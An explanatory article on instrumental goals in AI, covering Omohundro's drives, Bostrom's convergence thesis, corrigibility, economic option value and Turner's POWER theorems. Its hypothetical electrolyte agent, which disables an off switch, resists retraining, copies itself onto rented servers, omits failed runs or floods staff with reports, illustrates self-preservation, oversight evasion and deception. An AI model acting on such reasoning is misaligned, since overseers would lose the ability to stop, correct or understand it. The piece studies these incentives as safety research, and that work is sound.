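# Option value and flexible influence as instrumental goals for AI systems, and their compatibility with human control

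## What instrumental goals, flexible influence and human control mean

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else. AI safety researchers have argued since the late 2000s that capable AI systems with very different purposes would tend to share a few instrumental goals, including staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping choices open. This matters for human control because some ways of pursuing these goals, though not all, leave the people in charge of the system worse off.

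Suppose a laboratory asks an AI agent to spend a year searching for a better battery electrolyte, the material that carries charge between a battery's electrodes. The agent has a budget, a share of a computing cluster and permission to order experiments. With more computing time it could simulate more compounds, and with more money it could test more of them. It would also make more progress if nobody interrupted it. An agent working on a vaccine would benefit from the same things, since they have little to do with electrolytes.

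### Final goals and the means to them

The laboratory's agent engages in agentic planning, which Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes as making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains how developers get this behaviour from a language model. A user states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in.

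Finding the electrolyte is this agent's final goal, which it values for its own sake. Computing time and money are instrumental goals, which it values as means to that end. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. The laboratory's owners want to sell batteries, so for them finding the electrolyte is an instrumental goal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts as a means anything that may help bring about an end, whether by causing it, forming part of it, meeting a precondition for it, or preventing something that would have prevented it. If an AI system's end is a scientific discovery, ordering a solvent helps cause it, and staying switched on is a precondition. Backing up the data guards against a disk failure that would end the project, and disabling the off switch would, by the same logic, guard against a director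 who might end it.

Pursuing a means can also defeat the end it is meant to serve. The encyclopedia gives the example of a baker who needs both a loaf and a cake for a display. A giant loaf would supply the bread but use up all the flour. Similarly, an agent that spent eleven months raising money would use up time it needed for its goal. So "more resources" always means more resources whose benefit outweighs what the agent gives up to get them.

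Researchers describe such choices mathematically in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, a reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, and the agent tries to collect the largest total over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In decision theory, each final outcome has a utility, and the agent picks the course of action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Either way, the agent ends up with a policy, a rule that determines its action in each situation.

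The risk of interruption can lower an agent's expected utility. Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, and the agent has a 60 per cent chance of success if it runs all year but only a 10 per cent chance if someone stops it in the spring. If the chance of someone stopping it is one in five, its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.50. Removing the risk of interruption would raise this to 0.60. A grant that raised the full-year chance of success to 70 per cent, but left the risk of interruption unchanged, would raise it to 0.58. With these invented numbers, making sure that nobody stops it raises the agent's expected utility more than the grant does.

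The sum, though, leaves out the possibility that the director might stop the agent because the agent has misread the task, in which case the interruption could serve even the agent's own goal. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that people's power to override an agent lowers the expected attainment of almost any goal that does not depend on those people's welfare, but only if the agent treats the goal as settled and does not count the correction of its mistakes as a benefit of being overridden.

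### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The idea that such incentives are general goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that these systems will model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, act more and more like the rational agents of economics, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

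*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, uses a chess-playing robot to explain how instrumental goals arise. A system that can change its own software has reason to look for improvements, since a better algorithm helps in every later game. Because a careless change might alter its goals, it also has reason to work out exactly what they are. Inconsistent preferences would waste its resources: an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles and never be better off by its own standards. Removing every such weakness leads, in the limit, to an agent that maximizes expected utility. The robot also has reason to avoid being unplugged, since it could then win no more games, and more space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal. In a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal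 drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot would also benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in its goal counts against robbing a bank to get it.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from avoiding losses to full rationality. Tarsney adopts expected utility maximization as a working assumption but is sceptical that optimization will force agents to become expected utility maximizers. An agent that never meets anyone who tries to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them. But the conclusions about survival and resources require much less than full rationality. An agent that compares plans even roughly by their results will rank a year's research above three months of it.

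The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He starts from what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't infer a system's final goals from its intelligence. With his instrumental convergence thesis, he argues that we can still predict some of what such systems will pursue. Some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

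Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a human-like inner urge. He points out that most people file tax returns, but nobody would attribute this to a drive. Similarly, the electrolyte agent can seek computing power because it has worked out or learned that computing power helps, without having an appetite for it.

He lists five categories, and he hedges each of them more than later summaries tend to.

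- **Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being there, even if it places no value on survival as such. Software complicates this. If an exact copy could finish the electrolyte search, the original has little reason to protect itself in particular.
- **Goal preservation**, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity and regards as in a sense more fundamental than survival. If the laboratory retrained the agent in June to work on solar cells, less electrolyte research would get done, so the agent has a reason now to prevent the retraining. This covers final goals only; an agent drops and adopts subgoals all the time. There are exceptions even so, such as an agent that takes on a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will deal with it.
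- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and more information usually improve decisions. They also cost time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice to hand may have little use for more knowledge of its own.
- **Better technology**, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values, minus the cost of developing the technology and learning to use it.
- **Resources.** Here Bostrom goes furthest. Even an agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources without limit in order to check, and check again, that there really were 32, so long as the checking had no relevant cost and nothing better was left to do.

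The picture of unlimited acquisition applies to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can easily expand into space. Bostrom writes that agents without such technology may often find it not worth investing anything in getting more resources. That is much closer to the situation of the electrolyte agent, for which the value of pursuing a second cluster depends on its price. He also says the thesis predicts only that an agent will pursue these things and use them for its final goal, not which actions it will take to get them.

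### Keeping options open, and flexible influence

Bostrom's list has no separate entry for keeping options open. Clark notes that later work on power-seeking added one, meaning reaching and holding positions from which a larger set of goals remains achievable. The items already on the list are useful in large part because they keep options open, so the addition is only partly new.

An agent that has been shut down can't choose anything, so all its other options depend on survival. An agent that keeps its money until June, instead of spending it in January, can fund whichever compounds look best in June. Option value is the expected gain from being able to choose later, with more information, instead of committing now. Better technology widens the range of things an agent can build. The value of information also depends on having options. Bostrom observes that, in the standard model, information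 has no value to an agent if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions, as when a good test result arrives after the budget has been spent.

Goal preservation fits this pattern badly because it closes off an option. It prevents the agent from coming to want something else, which ensures that its later choices will serve its present goal.

Flexible influence is influence over the future whose use can be decided later. Money is the clearest example, and others include computing power, general knowledge and a position of trust in an organization. Resources already committed to one purpose, such as a non-refundable order for a single solvent or a furnace that can process only one material, lack a second use. Committed resources are often more productive, however, and the electrolyte agent will find nothing if it never commits to an experiment. The difference is one of degree and can change,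 because a resource's flexibility depends on the available technology and on whether people are willing to trade for it.

The more flexible a resource is, the less an observer can learn from seeing an agent acquire it. The laboratory can roughly predict what its agent is about to do from an order for lithium salts, but it can infer almost nothing from a growing cash balance. This is partly why writers on AI risk worry about power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, which several of them have tried to define formally. Tarsney suggests that many, if not all, of the proposed convergent goals fall under power. The strategy-stealing assumption also concerns flexible influence. It is the conjecture that people with AI systems on their side could gather as much of this influence as rival systems with other aims.

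### What it takes for people to stay in control

Human control over an AI system means that people can stop or correct it, understand what it is doing, and decide how its resources are used.

Most of the technical work concerns stopping and correcting AI systems, and uses the term corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe a corrigible agent as one that "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they set at least four requirements. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when these break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as it changes itself or builds new agents, so it may build only corrigible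 ones.

They do not expect agents to behave this way by default. Suppose an agent maximizes a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. The agent judges its options by U, and becoming a U*-maximizer would score badly by that measure. So even though it knows what its programmers intended, it has an incentive to prevent the correction, and possibly to hide that there is anything to correct.

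More recent definitions are often narrower. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls goals corrigible if they allow changes requested through designated channels. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers only shutdown, not deception or the repair of safety measures. It requires good behaviour only in specified circumstances, and it drops an earlier requirement that agents never try to cause their own shutdown, because an agent about to do something catastrophic might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, take a broader approach. They define a variant of corrigibility, shutdown instructability, and show that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, the retention of human autonomy and the avoidance of harm to the user.

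The four requirements of Soares and colleagues thoroughly cover stopping and correcting an agent, and the ban on deception protects part of people's understanding. But they barely cover who decides what the resources are for. An agent could obey every shutdown command and answer every question truthfully while deciding on its own how to spend the laboratory's money.

An agent can gain resources without weakening any of the three abilities. Suppose the electrolyte agent asks for twice its share of the cluster, using the same request form as everyone else, and the director grants it for three months. The extra jobs run under the agent's usual account and appear in the usual logs, and the off switch stops them too. The agent now has more options. The laboratory has given up some computing time, but it did so by choice and can take the time back.

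The same agent could get its computing time in other ways. It could copy itself onto rented servers without the laboratory's knowledge, and the off switch would then no longer stop it. It could also leave the switch alone but become the only one that knows how the experiments fit together, so that stopping it would lose the year's work. Clark stresses that an agent can make people less likely to use an override without harming anyone, and that in the extreme case people formally keep a veto but can never use it.

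The agent can weaken the staff's understanding of the project by concealing information, such as by leaving failed runs out of its reports. Honest reports can also weaken it if there are too many to read. If the larger share of the cluster lets the agent produce four hundred honest reports a day and the staff can read forty, they will soon lose track of the project.

The control people lose over resources is separate from the flexible influence an agent gains, though the two often change together. If the agent moves funds into an account that only it can draw on, both happen. If it instead signs a three-year supply contract in the laboratory's name, it gains no flexible influence, because the contract ties the money to one purpose. But the laboratory can no longer decide how to spend that money, and switching the agent off will not bring it back.

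The remaining questions are when agents have reason to seek more options, and whether they can do so while people can still stop them, understand them and decide what their resources are for.

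## Why keeping options open has value under uncertainty

In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value the ability to decide later. They were mostly thinking about forests and factories, but the reasoning applies to anyone who compares plans by their expected results.

Suppose a laboratory can fund only one of two projects, A and B. One of them will turn out to be worth 100 and the other nothing, with even odds. Choosing now is worth 50 on average, because either choice has an even chance of being right. If the laboratory can learn which one is valuable before choosing, it will always choose correctly, so waiting is worth 100 minus whatever the delay costs. It should wait if the delay costs less than 50.

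That 50 is the option value. Writing E for the expected value, the general formula is:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The first term is the average value of choosing the better project in each situation. The second is the value of the project that is better on average across the situations. The difference is never negative, since a laboratory that learns the answer can still pick the project it would have picked anyway. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives this from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, and notes that it does not depend on risk aversion. Even a laboratory indifferent between a sure 50 and a coin toss for 100 can gain from waiting.

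The gain depends on how likely a wrong choice is and how much value it would lose. If the projects were going to be worth 60 and 40 instead of 100 and 0, committing immediately would still be worth 50, but learning which was better before choosing would be worth only 60, so the option value would fall to 10. With the original values of 100 and 0, it would also be 10 if the laboratory were already 90 per cent sure that A was the better project.

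### Decisions that nobody can undo

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) brought option value into environmental economics. Henry's example was a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

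In Fisher's two-period version, a planner either develops a piece of land permanently now or preserves it and decides again later, after learning what each use is worth. The value of preserving it now is the first period's benefit plus E[max] of the two later uses. A conventional analyst mistakenly uses max E instead of E[max], as if the planner had to settle the later use today. This undervalues preservation by exactly the option value but doesn't change the value of development, which leaves nothing to decide later.

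Arrow and Fisher called this difference quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older "option value" that reflects risk aversion and can be negative. Quasi-option value can also be a reason not to commit to preserving a forest. In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, waiting and then preserving a forest is worth 320 if the forest turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 in either case. With even odds, a government that waits and then chooses can expect 230, while one that promises now to preserve the forest forever can expect 190.

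Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a call option on a share, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy it at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the value of the lost option is part of the factory's cost. Bernanke (1980) had already stated in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

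A profitable project may therefore be worth postponing. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives the example of a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with even odds. Its expected profit is 1, so a firm following the usual rule would invest now. But a firm that waits one period learns the return before investing. It then invests only if the return is 4, which gives a profit of 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. If profit next period counts for 0.9 of profit now, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35. Investing now is better only if profit next period counts for less than two-thirds of profit now.

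Fisher argued that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value were equivalent. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate (2005) with showing that they differ, as they do for the same project. Quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that the firm waits. Waiting and then investing blindly has an expected value of 0.9, and learning raises this by 0.45 to 1.35. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net gain from being free to wait, which is 0.35 because investing at once is worth 1. If later profit counted for only half as much as immediate profit, learning would still add 0.25, but the net gain would be zero because the firm would do better to invest at once. So an agent can value what it would learn by waiting and still be better off acting now.

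### Not knowing what one will want

The firm and the planner know what they value and are unsure about the world. A person can also be unsure about their own future tastes. Kreps (1979) formalized this case in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* by considering choices between menus, which are sets of things from which someone will later pick one.

Suppose you are booking a restaurant for next week and are equally likely to want fish or pasta on the night. The dish you want is worth 10 to you, and the other is worth 2. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 6 on average, while one that serves both is worth 10. If you already knew which dish you would want, the second would add nothing.

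Kreps's main condition is that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. He allowed the combined menu to be strictly better than either part, as it is here. He also required that if adding some items to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first brings none either. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions behaves as if they were averaging over a set of possible future tastes and taking the best item on the menu under each. This is the same E[max] calculation, except that the uncertainty is about future tastes rather than the state of the world.

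Different sets of future tastes can produce the same ranking of menus, so the theorem does not identify which tastes the person has in mind. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) made the set essentially unique by allowing a richer set of choices. Its model also allows for people who prefer commitment in some contingencies, as a dieter might prefer a menu without cake.

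An AI agent with a fixed final goal has no doubts about its future tastes, so its option value has to come from uncertainty about the world. A machine that is unsure what people want from it is more like a diner who doesn't yet know what they will want to eat. The off-switch game assumes this kind of uncertainty.

### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it decides. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

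For the proof, suppose an experiment has several possible results. For each act j and result k, let f(j, k) be the probability of the result multiplied by the expected utility of the act given that result. An agent that skips the experiment must choose the same act whatever the result, so the highest expected utility it can get is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An agent that runs the experiment can choose the best act for each result, which gives it Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). This is at least as high, because the agent could still choose the same act every time, and it is strictly higher unless a single act is best whatever the result. Tarsney describes the same fact in terms of options, saying that free information leaves an agent with every prospect it already had and may add new ones.

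Imperfect information can still be valuable. In the two-project example, a test that is right 80 per cent of the time raises the expected result from 50 to 80, while one that is right half the time adds nothing. But if the laboratory is already 90 per cent sure of A, even the 80 per cent test has no value. A result in favour of B would lower the laboratory's confidence in A only to about 69 per cent, so the laboratory would still choose A.

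Good's proof assumes that learning something does not itself change what the acts are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) gives cases where it does. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography might reasonably refuse a free plot summary, because knowing the villain would spoil the novel. Or suppose a predictor has filled two boxes differently depending on whether she expected the chooser to look out of the window first. Looking changes what the chooser believes about the boxes and leads to a worse choice. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least under the decision theories they consider plausible. These exceptions matter little when an agent with precise beliefs is checking a fact about chemistry.

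### When waiting is not worth it

Uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait. If the laboratory will know no more in June than it does in January, it will face the same even odds and expected value of 50, minus the loss from the delay. Sometimes, as with an experiment, acting is the only way to learn more.

Delay can also do lasting damage. The OECD chapter uses climate policy as an example. Waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending, but the planet warms in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too. The calculation has to include both effects, and the theory does not determine in advance which is larger.

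Estimates of option value vary widely. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than questions about how to value the forest. It also cites Corrigan and colleagues (2008), who asked people what they would pay for cleaner water in an Iowa lake. The cost of committing now, without another year to learn, was more than 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay. That survey had only 158 respondents and dealt with hypothetical payments, so the figure is weak evidence about decisions in general.

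Waiting also matters less when a choice is easy to reverse. Suppose the laboratory starts on A now and can switch to B for a fee once it learns the answer. It will pay the fee half the time, so with a fee of 20 it can expect 90. Waiting is better only if the delay costs less than 10. With no fee, the laboratory loses nothing by starting at once. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* similarly concludes that uncertainty does not affect when firms make reversible investments.

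In all-or-nothing choices like these, the prospect of learning counts in favour of the reversible option. It usually does so too when the choice is how much to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails for decision makers who are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

### When fewer options are better

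So far nobody else has reacted to the laboratory's options. When other people do react, having more options can leave an agent worse off.

Suppose the laboratory needs a custom solvent that is worth 10 to it. A supplier can make the solvent only by spending 4 on equipment that has no other use. They agree on a price of 6, so the laboratory would gain 4 and the supplier 2. Once the supplier has bought the equipment, however, the laboratory could refuse to pay more than 1. The supplier would accept, since it can't recover the 4 and 1 is better than nothing. The laboratory would then gain 9 and the supplier would lose 3.

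| What happens | Laboratory | Supplier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supplier does not build | 0 | 0 |
| Supplier builds, laboratory pays 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Supplier builds, laboratory pays 1 | 9 | −3 |

If the laboratory remains free to choose its price later, the supplier can foresee that the price will be too low and will not build, so the laboratory gains nothing. If the laboratory first signs a binding contract to pay 6, the supplier builds and the laboratory gains 4. The laboratory does better by giving up the option to set the price later, even though that option looked the most valuable.

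The commitment works only if the supplier believes it. If the supplier thinks there is a probability p that the laboratory will break the contract and pay 1, building is worth 2(1 − p) − 3p, or 2 − 5p, to the supplier, so it will not build if p is above 40 per cent. Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse therefore holds only when the menu does not affect what others do. This is also why Bostrom made an exception for agents that adopt a new final goal of keeping their promises.

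### Why general-purpose resources gain from uncertainty and time

Option value helps explain why an agent might prefer money to a machine that does its present job better. Suppose a specialized furnace is worth 100 if a laboratory needs it and nothing otherwise. The same budget held as cash is worth 70 whatever the laboratory needs, because buying equipment later costs more. The laboratory should buy the furnace if it is more than 70 per cent sure of needing it. But if the furnace is only one of two equally likely needs, it is worth 50 on average, and if it is one of four, it is worth 25, both less than the cash.

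A longer horizon has a similar effect because needs have more time to change. Suppose the furnace produces 100 a year while the laboratory needs it, and flexible equipment produces 70 a year whatever the laboratory needs. The furnace suits this year's work, but each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the work will change permanently and make the furnace useless.

| Years of use | Expected total, furnace | Total, flexible equipment |
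|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 70 |
| 3 | 244 | 210 |
| 5 | 336 | 350 |
| 10 | 446 | 700 |

The furnace is the better purchase for a project of up to four years, and the flexible equipment is better after that. But if the agent values each year at less than about 68 per cent of the year before, the furnace is better however long the project lasts. An agent that has a short task or heavily discounts the future therefore has much less reason to gather general-purpose resources than one planning for decades.

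The figures also depend on the assumption that flexible resources can meet any need. Tarsney points out that treating money, energy or computing power as useful for every possible end is quite an idealization, and that most real choices open some possibilities while closing others.

All of these calculations concern the choosing agent's own uncertainty. An agent that is sure it needs the furnace will buy it, even if an outside observer has no idea what the agent wants. To predict the behaviour of an agent with unknown goals, an observer has to average over goals instead of over states of the world, as Alexander Turner and colleagues do with POWER, their measure of the best value an agent can attain from a given state.

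## Mathematical results on why most reward functions favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced POWER and proved that in certain environments, most reward functions make it best to keep options open.

### States, rewards and visits

The setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the chosen action. The agent sees the whole state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of future rewards, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. If γ is close to 1, the agent is far-sighted.

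Turner and colleagues compare many reward functions in one environment by separating where an agent goes from the reward it gets there. A policy produces a discounted visit distribution, which records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and an agent starts in a corridor, walks into a workshop and stays there. The corridor gets a count of 1. The workshop gets 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which also comes to 1. The policy's value is the sum of each state's count times its reward. If the corridor has a reward of 0.2 and the workshop 0.8, the policy's value is 1.0.

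An agent's options in a state are the visit distributions it can produce from there. A state with no exit offers only one. Some options never matter, such as alternating for ever between two states when the agent could stay in the better one. Turner and colleagues call these options dominated and can ignore them when comparing states.

### POWER, and why extra options add less and less

Let V\*(s) be the value of the best policy from state s, and R(s) the reward of s itself. The definition is:

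POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is an average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. In the corridor example, if staying in the workshop is the best policy, V\*(s) − R(s) is 0.8 and the factor is 1, so this reward function contributes the workshop's reward, 0.8, to the average.

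Like option value, this is an expected maximum (E[max]), because each agent in the average knows its own reward function and picks what is best under it.

The result depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all assign reward only to shutdown, shutdown has the most POWER. A simple neutral choice is to draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Now suppose an agent makes a single choice among k outcomes and stays in the one it picks. All k rewards fall below x with probability xᵏ, so the highest reward averages k/(k + 1). If the agent can also choose shutdown, there are k + 1 outcomes, each equally likely to have the highest reward. An agent choosing between shutdown and a room with three outcomes therefore prefers shutdown one time in four.

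| Outcomes in the room | Average value of the best one | Gain from the last outcome added | Share of reward functions that favour shutdown |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.500 | – | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 1/11 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 1/101 |

The gain from each extra outcome shrinks quickly. If making each one available reduced the agent's reward by 0.04, adding a fourth would be worthwhile but adding a fifth would not. An agent that already knows its reward function has even less use for most additions, since a new outcome helps only if the agent prefers it to all the others. By these figures, nearly every agent with a hundred alternatives to shutdown has a reason to avoid it, but hardly any reason to acquire another alternative.

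How quickly the gains shrink depends on the distribution. Uniform rewards have a ceiling of 1, so the best of a few draws is already close to it. With exponentially distributed rewards, which have no ceiling, the kth outcome adds 1/k of the average reward. The hundredth adds 0.01 of that average, about a hundred times what it adds with uniform rewards.

POWER also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal introduction to the paper, gives the example of an agent that can take candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If the agent cares only about the next step, it has two options, candy and waiting, and its POWER is 2/3. If it cares mainly about where it ends up, it has three options, candy, chocolate and a hug, and its POWER is 3/4. The short-sighted agent waits half the time, and the far-sighted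 agent waits two-thirds of the time.

Reversible moves hardly change a far-sighted agent's POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

Turner and colleagues also define a second version of POWER, based on the policies an agent actually knows how to find. Some policy would have a person pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that the person has the power to win. Under this definition, an agent can gain power just by learning. In their example there are five final states, two of which are behind actions that the agent would almost never discover by trial and error. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent acting at random averages 0.5, the same as if it had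 no choice. An agent that knows how to reach three of the states averages 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five averages 0.83.

### What "most" means

Nobody knows whether the goals of future AI systems will resemble uniform draws. The main theorems avoid that assumption by counting rearrangements of a reward function. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made by reassigning its numbers among the states.

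*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example based on Pac-Man. A player can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, which together form an orbit. Dying has the highest utility in two of the assignments and eating a fruit has the highest in the other four, so most of the orbit favours staying alive.

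Formally, "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half. The definition also gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice.

The first theorem is that states with more options have more POWER. It applies when the options in state s contain a copy of those in state s′, meaning that some way of swapping pairs of states, leaving the rest alone, turns every undominated option in s′ into an option in s. Then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions, whatever the discount rate. If s also has an undominated option outside the copy, it is not true that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most reward distributions.

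Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a junction where an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has two inner states. The agent can stay in either state on the right, but on the left it can stay in only one and must leave the other immediately. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.50 at shutdown, 0.59 at the left-hand state where the agent can stay, and 0.67 at either inner state on the right.

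The proof pairs each reward function that makes the left room better with its own partner that makes the right room better, formed by swapping the rewards of the two rooms' states. The left room therefore can't be better under a majority of reward functions.

The second theorem is that preserving options tends to be optimal. Suppose an agent can take action a or a′, and its options after a contain a copy of its options after a′. Suppose also that it can reach the states on either branch only by taking one of these actions, or an equivalent one, at this point. Then a is optimal at least as often as a′ across most of every orbit, again for any discount rate. Without the separation between branches, an agent could choose the smaller branch and cross to the larger one later.

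Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such exact symmetries are rare. They get a more widely applicable result for agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends only on where the agent ends up staying or circulating, so a long detour on the way there doesn't lower it. If similar conditions on copying and separation hold, the agent tends to end up in whichever part of the environment offers more ways to stay or circulate.

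It follows that such an agent tends not to stay for ever in any particular state if it could stay in others. It may still pass through that state, as a robot may cross a spot of floor where it wouldn't stay for ever. But if the model represents shutdown as one state with no exit, the agent can't pass through it, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

Most reward functions can favour an option that gives the agent less POWER. In one of the paper's counterexamples, an agent can go north to a state with access to three lasting outcomes, or northeast to a state with access to two of them. Going north gives it more POWER (0.75 against 0.67), but going northeast is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because north is a detour if the agent wants either of the two shared outcomes. As Turner points out in his introduction to the paper, an optimal agent will also usually lose POWER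 at some point by giving up its other options to take the one it wants, just as consumers earn money in order to use it.

### Resources, imperfect agents and trained goals

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that deals directly with resources. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region. Some actions require resources, which the agent can collect in one region and use in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when an agent will take resources from a region whose condition it doesn't care about.

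Their answer uses a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that yields resources and replaces whatever it used up, just as a solar panel generates the energy used to make it. If those resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. This remains true if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it loses less there than it gains elsewhere.

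They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. An agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently but yields one unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Regions A and B have four bits each, and A starts as all 0s. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in A and is indifferent to B. Using A alone, it has to burn two bits to flip the other two, which gives it two 1s. By burning all of B, it can flip all four bits in A. If it also valued leaving B untouched, it would leave B alone only if that were worth at least as much to it as two more 1s in A.

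This result doesn't require counting reward functions, because the gain depends on what the resources can do. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that extra resources can never hurt the agent, which rules out cases like the solvent contract. They also assume an agent that finds the best strategy in the whole universe, and they write that their model can't show when a limited agent would start to behave this way. Their model does allow for trade, and an agent cooperates with others as long as that yields more than taking what they have.

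Turner and Tadepalli relax the assumption of optimal behaviour. They consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if every setting that leads it to choose A has a rearrangement that leads it to choose B. If each setting that leads to A has n such rearrangements, and no two of these settings have a rearrangement in common, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

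A procedure can be retargetable without being intelligent. For example, a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is retargetable, and five of its six settings lead to survival. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing the setting does not affect its choice. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), takes a narrower approach and extends the original comparisons of POWER to agents that are slightly less than optimal.

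Retargetability is a property of the training procedure, while power-seeking is a behaviour of the trained agent. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the connection with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game about searching rooms for keys, swords and other items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no reward for items elsewhere can train it to do so. An algorithm that explores better can find the sword a few rooms away. If a high reward for keys would train its agent to stay in the first room, giving that reward for swords instead would train the agent to leave.

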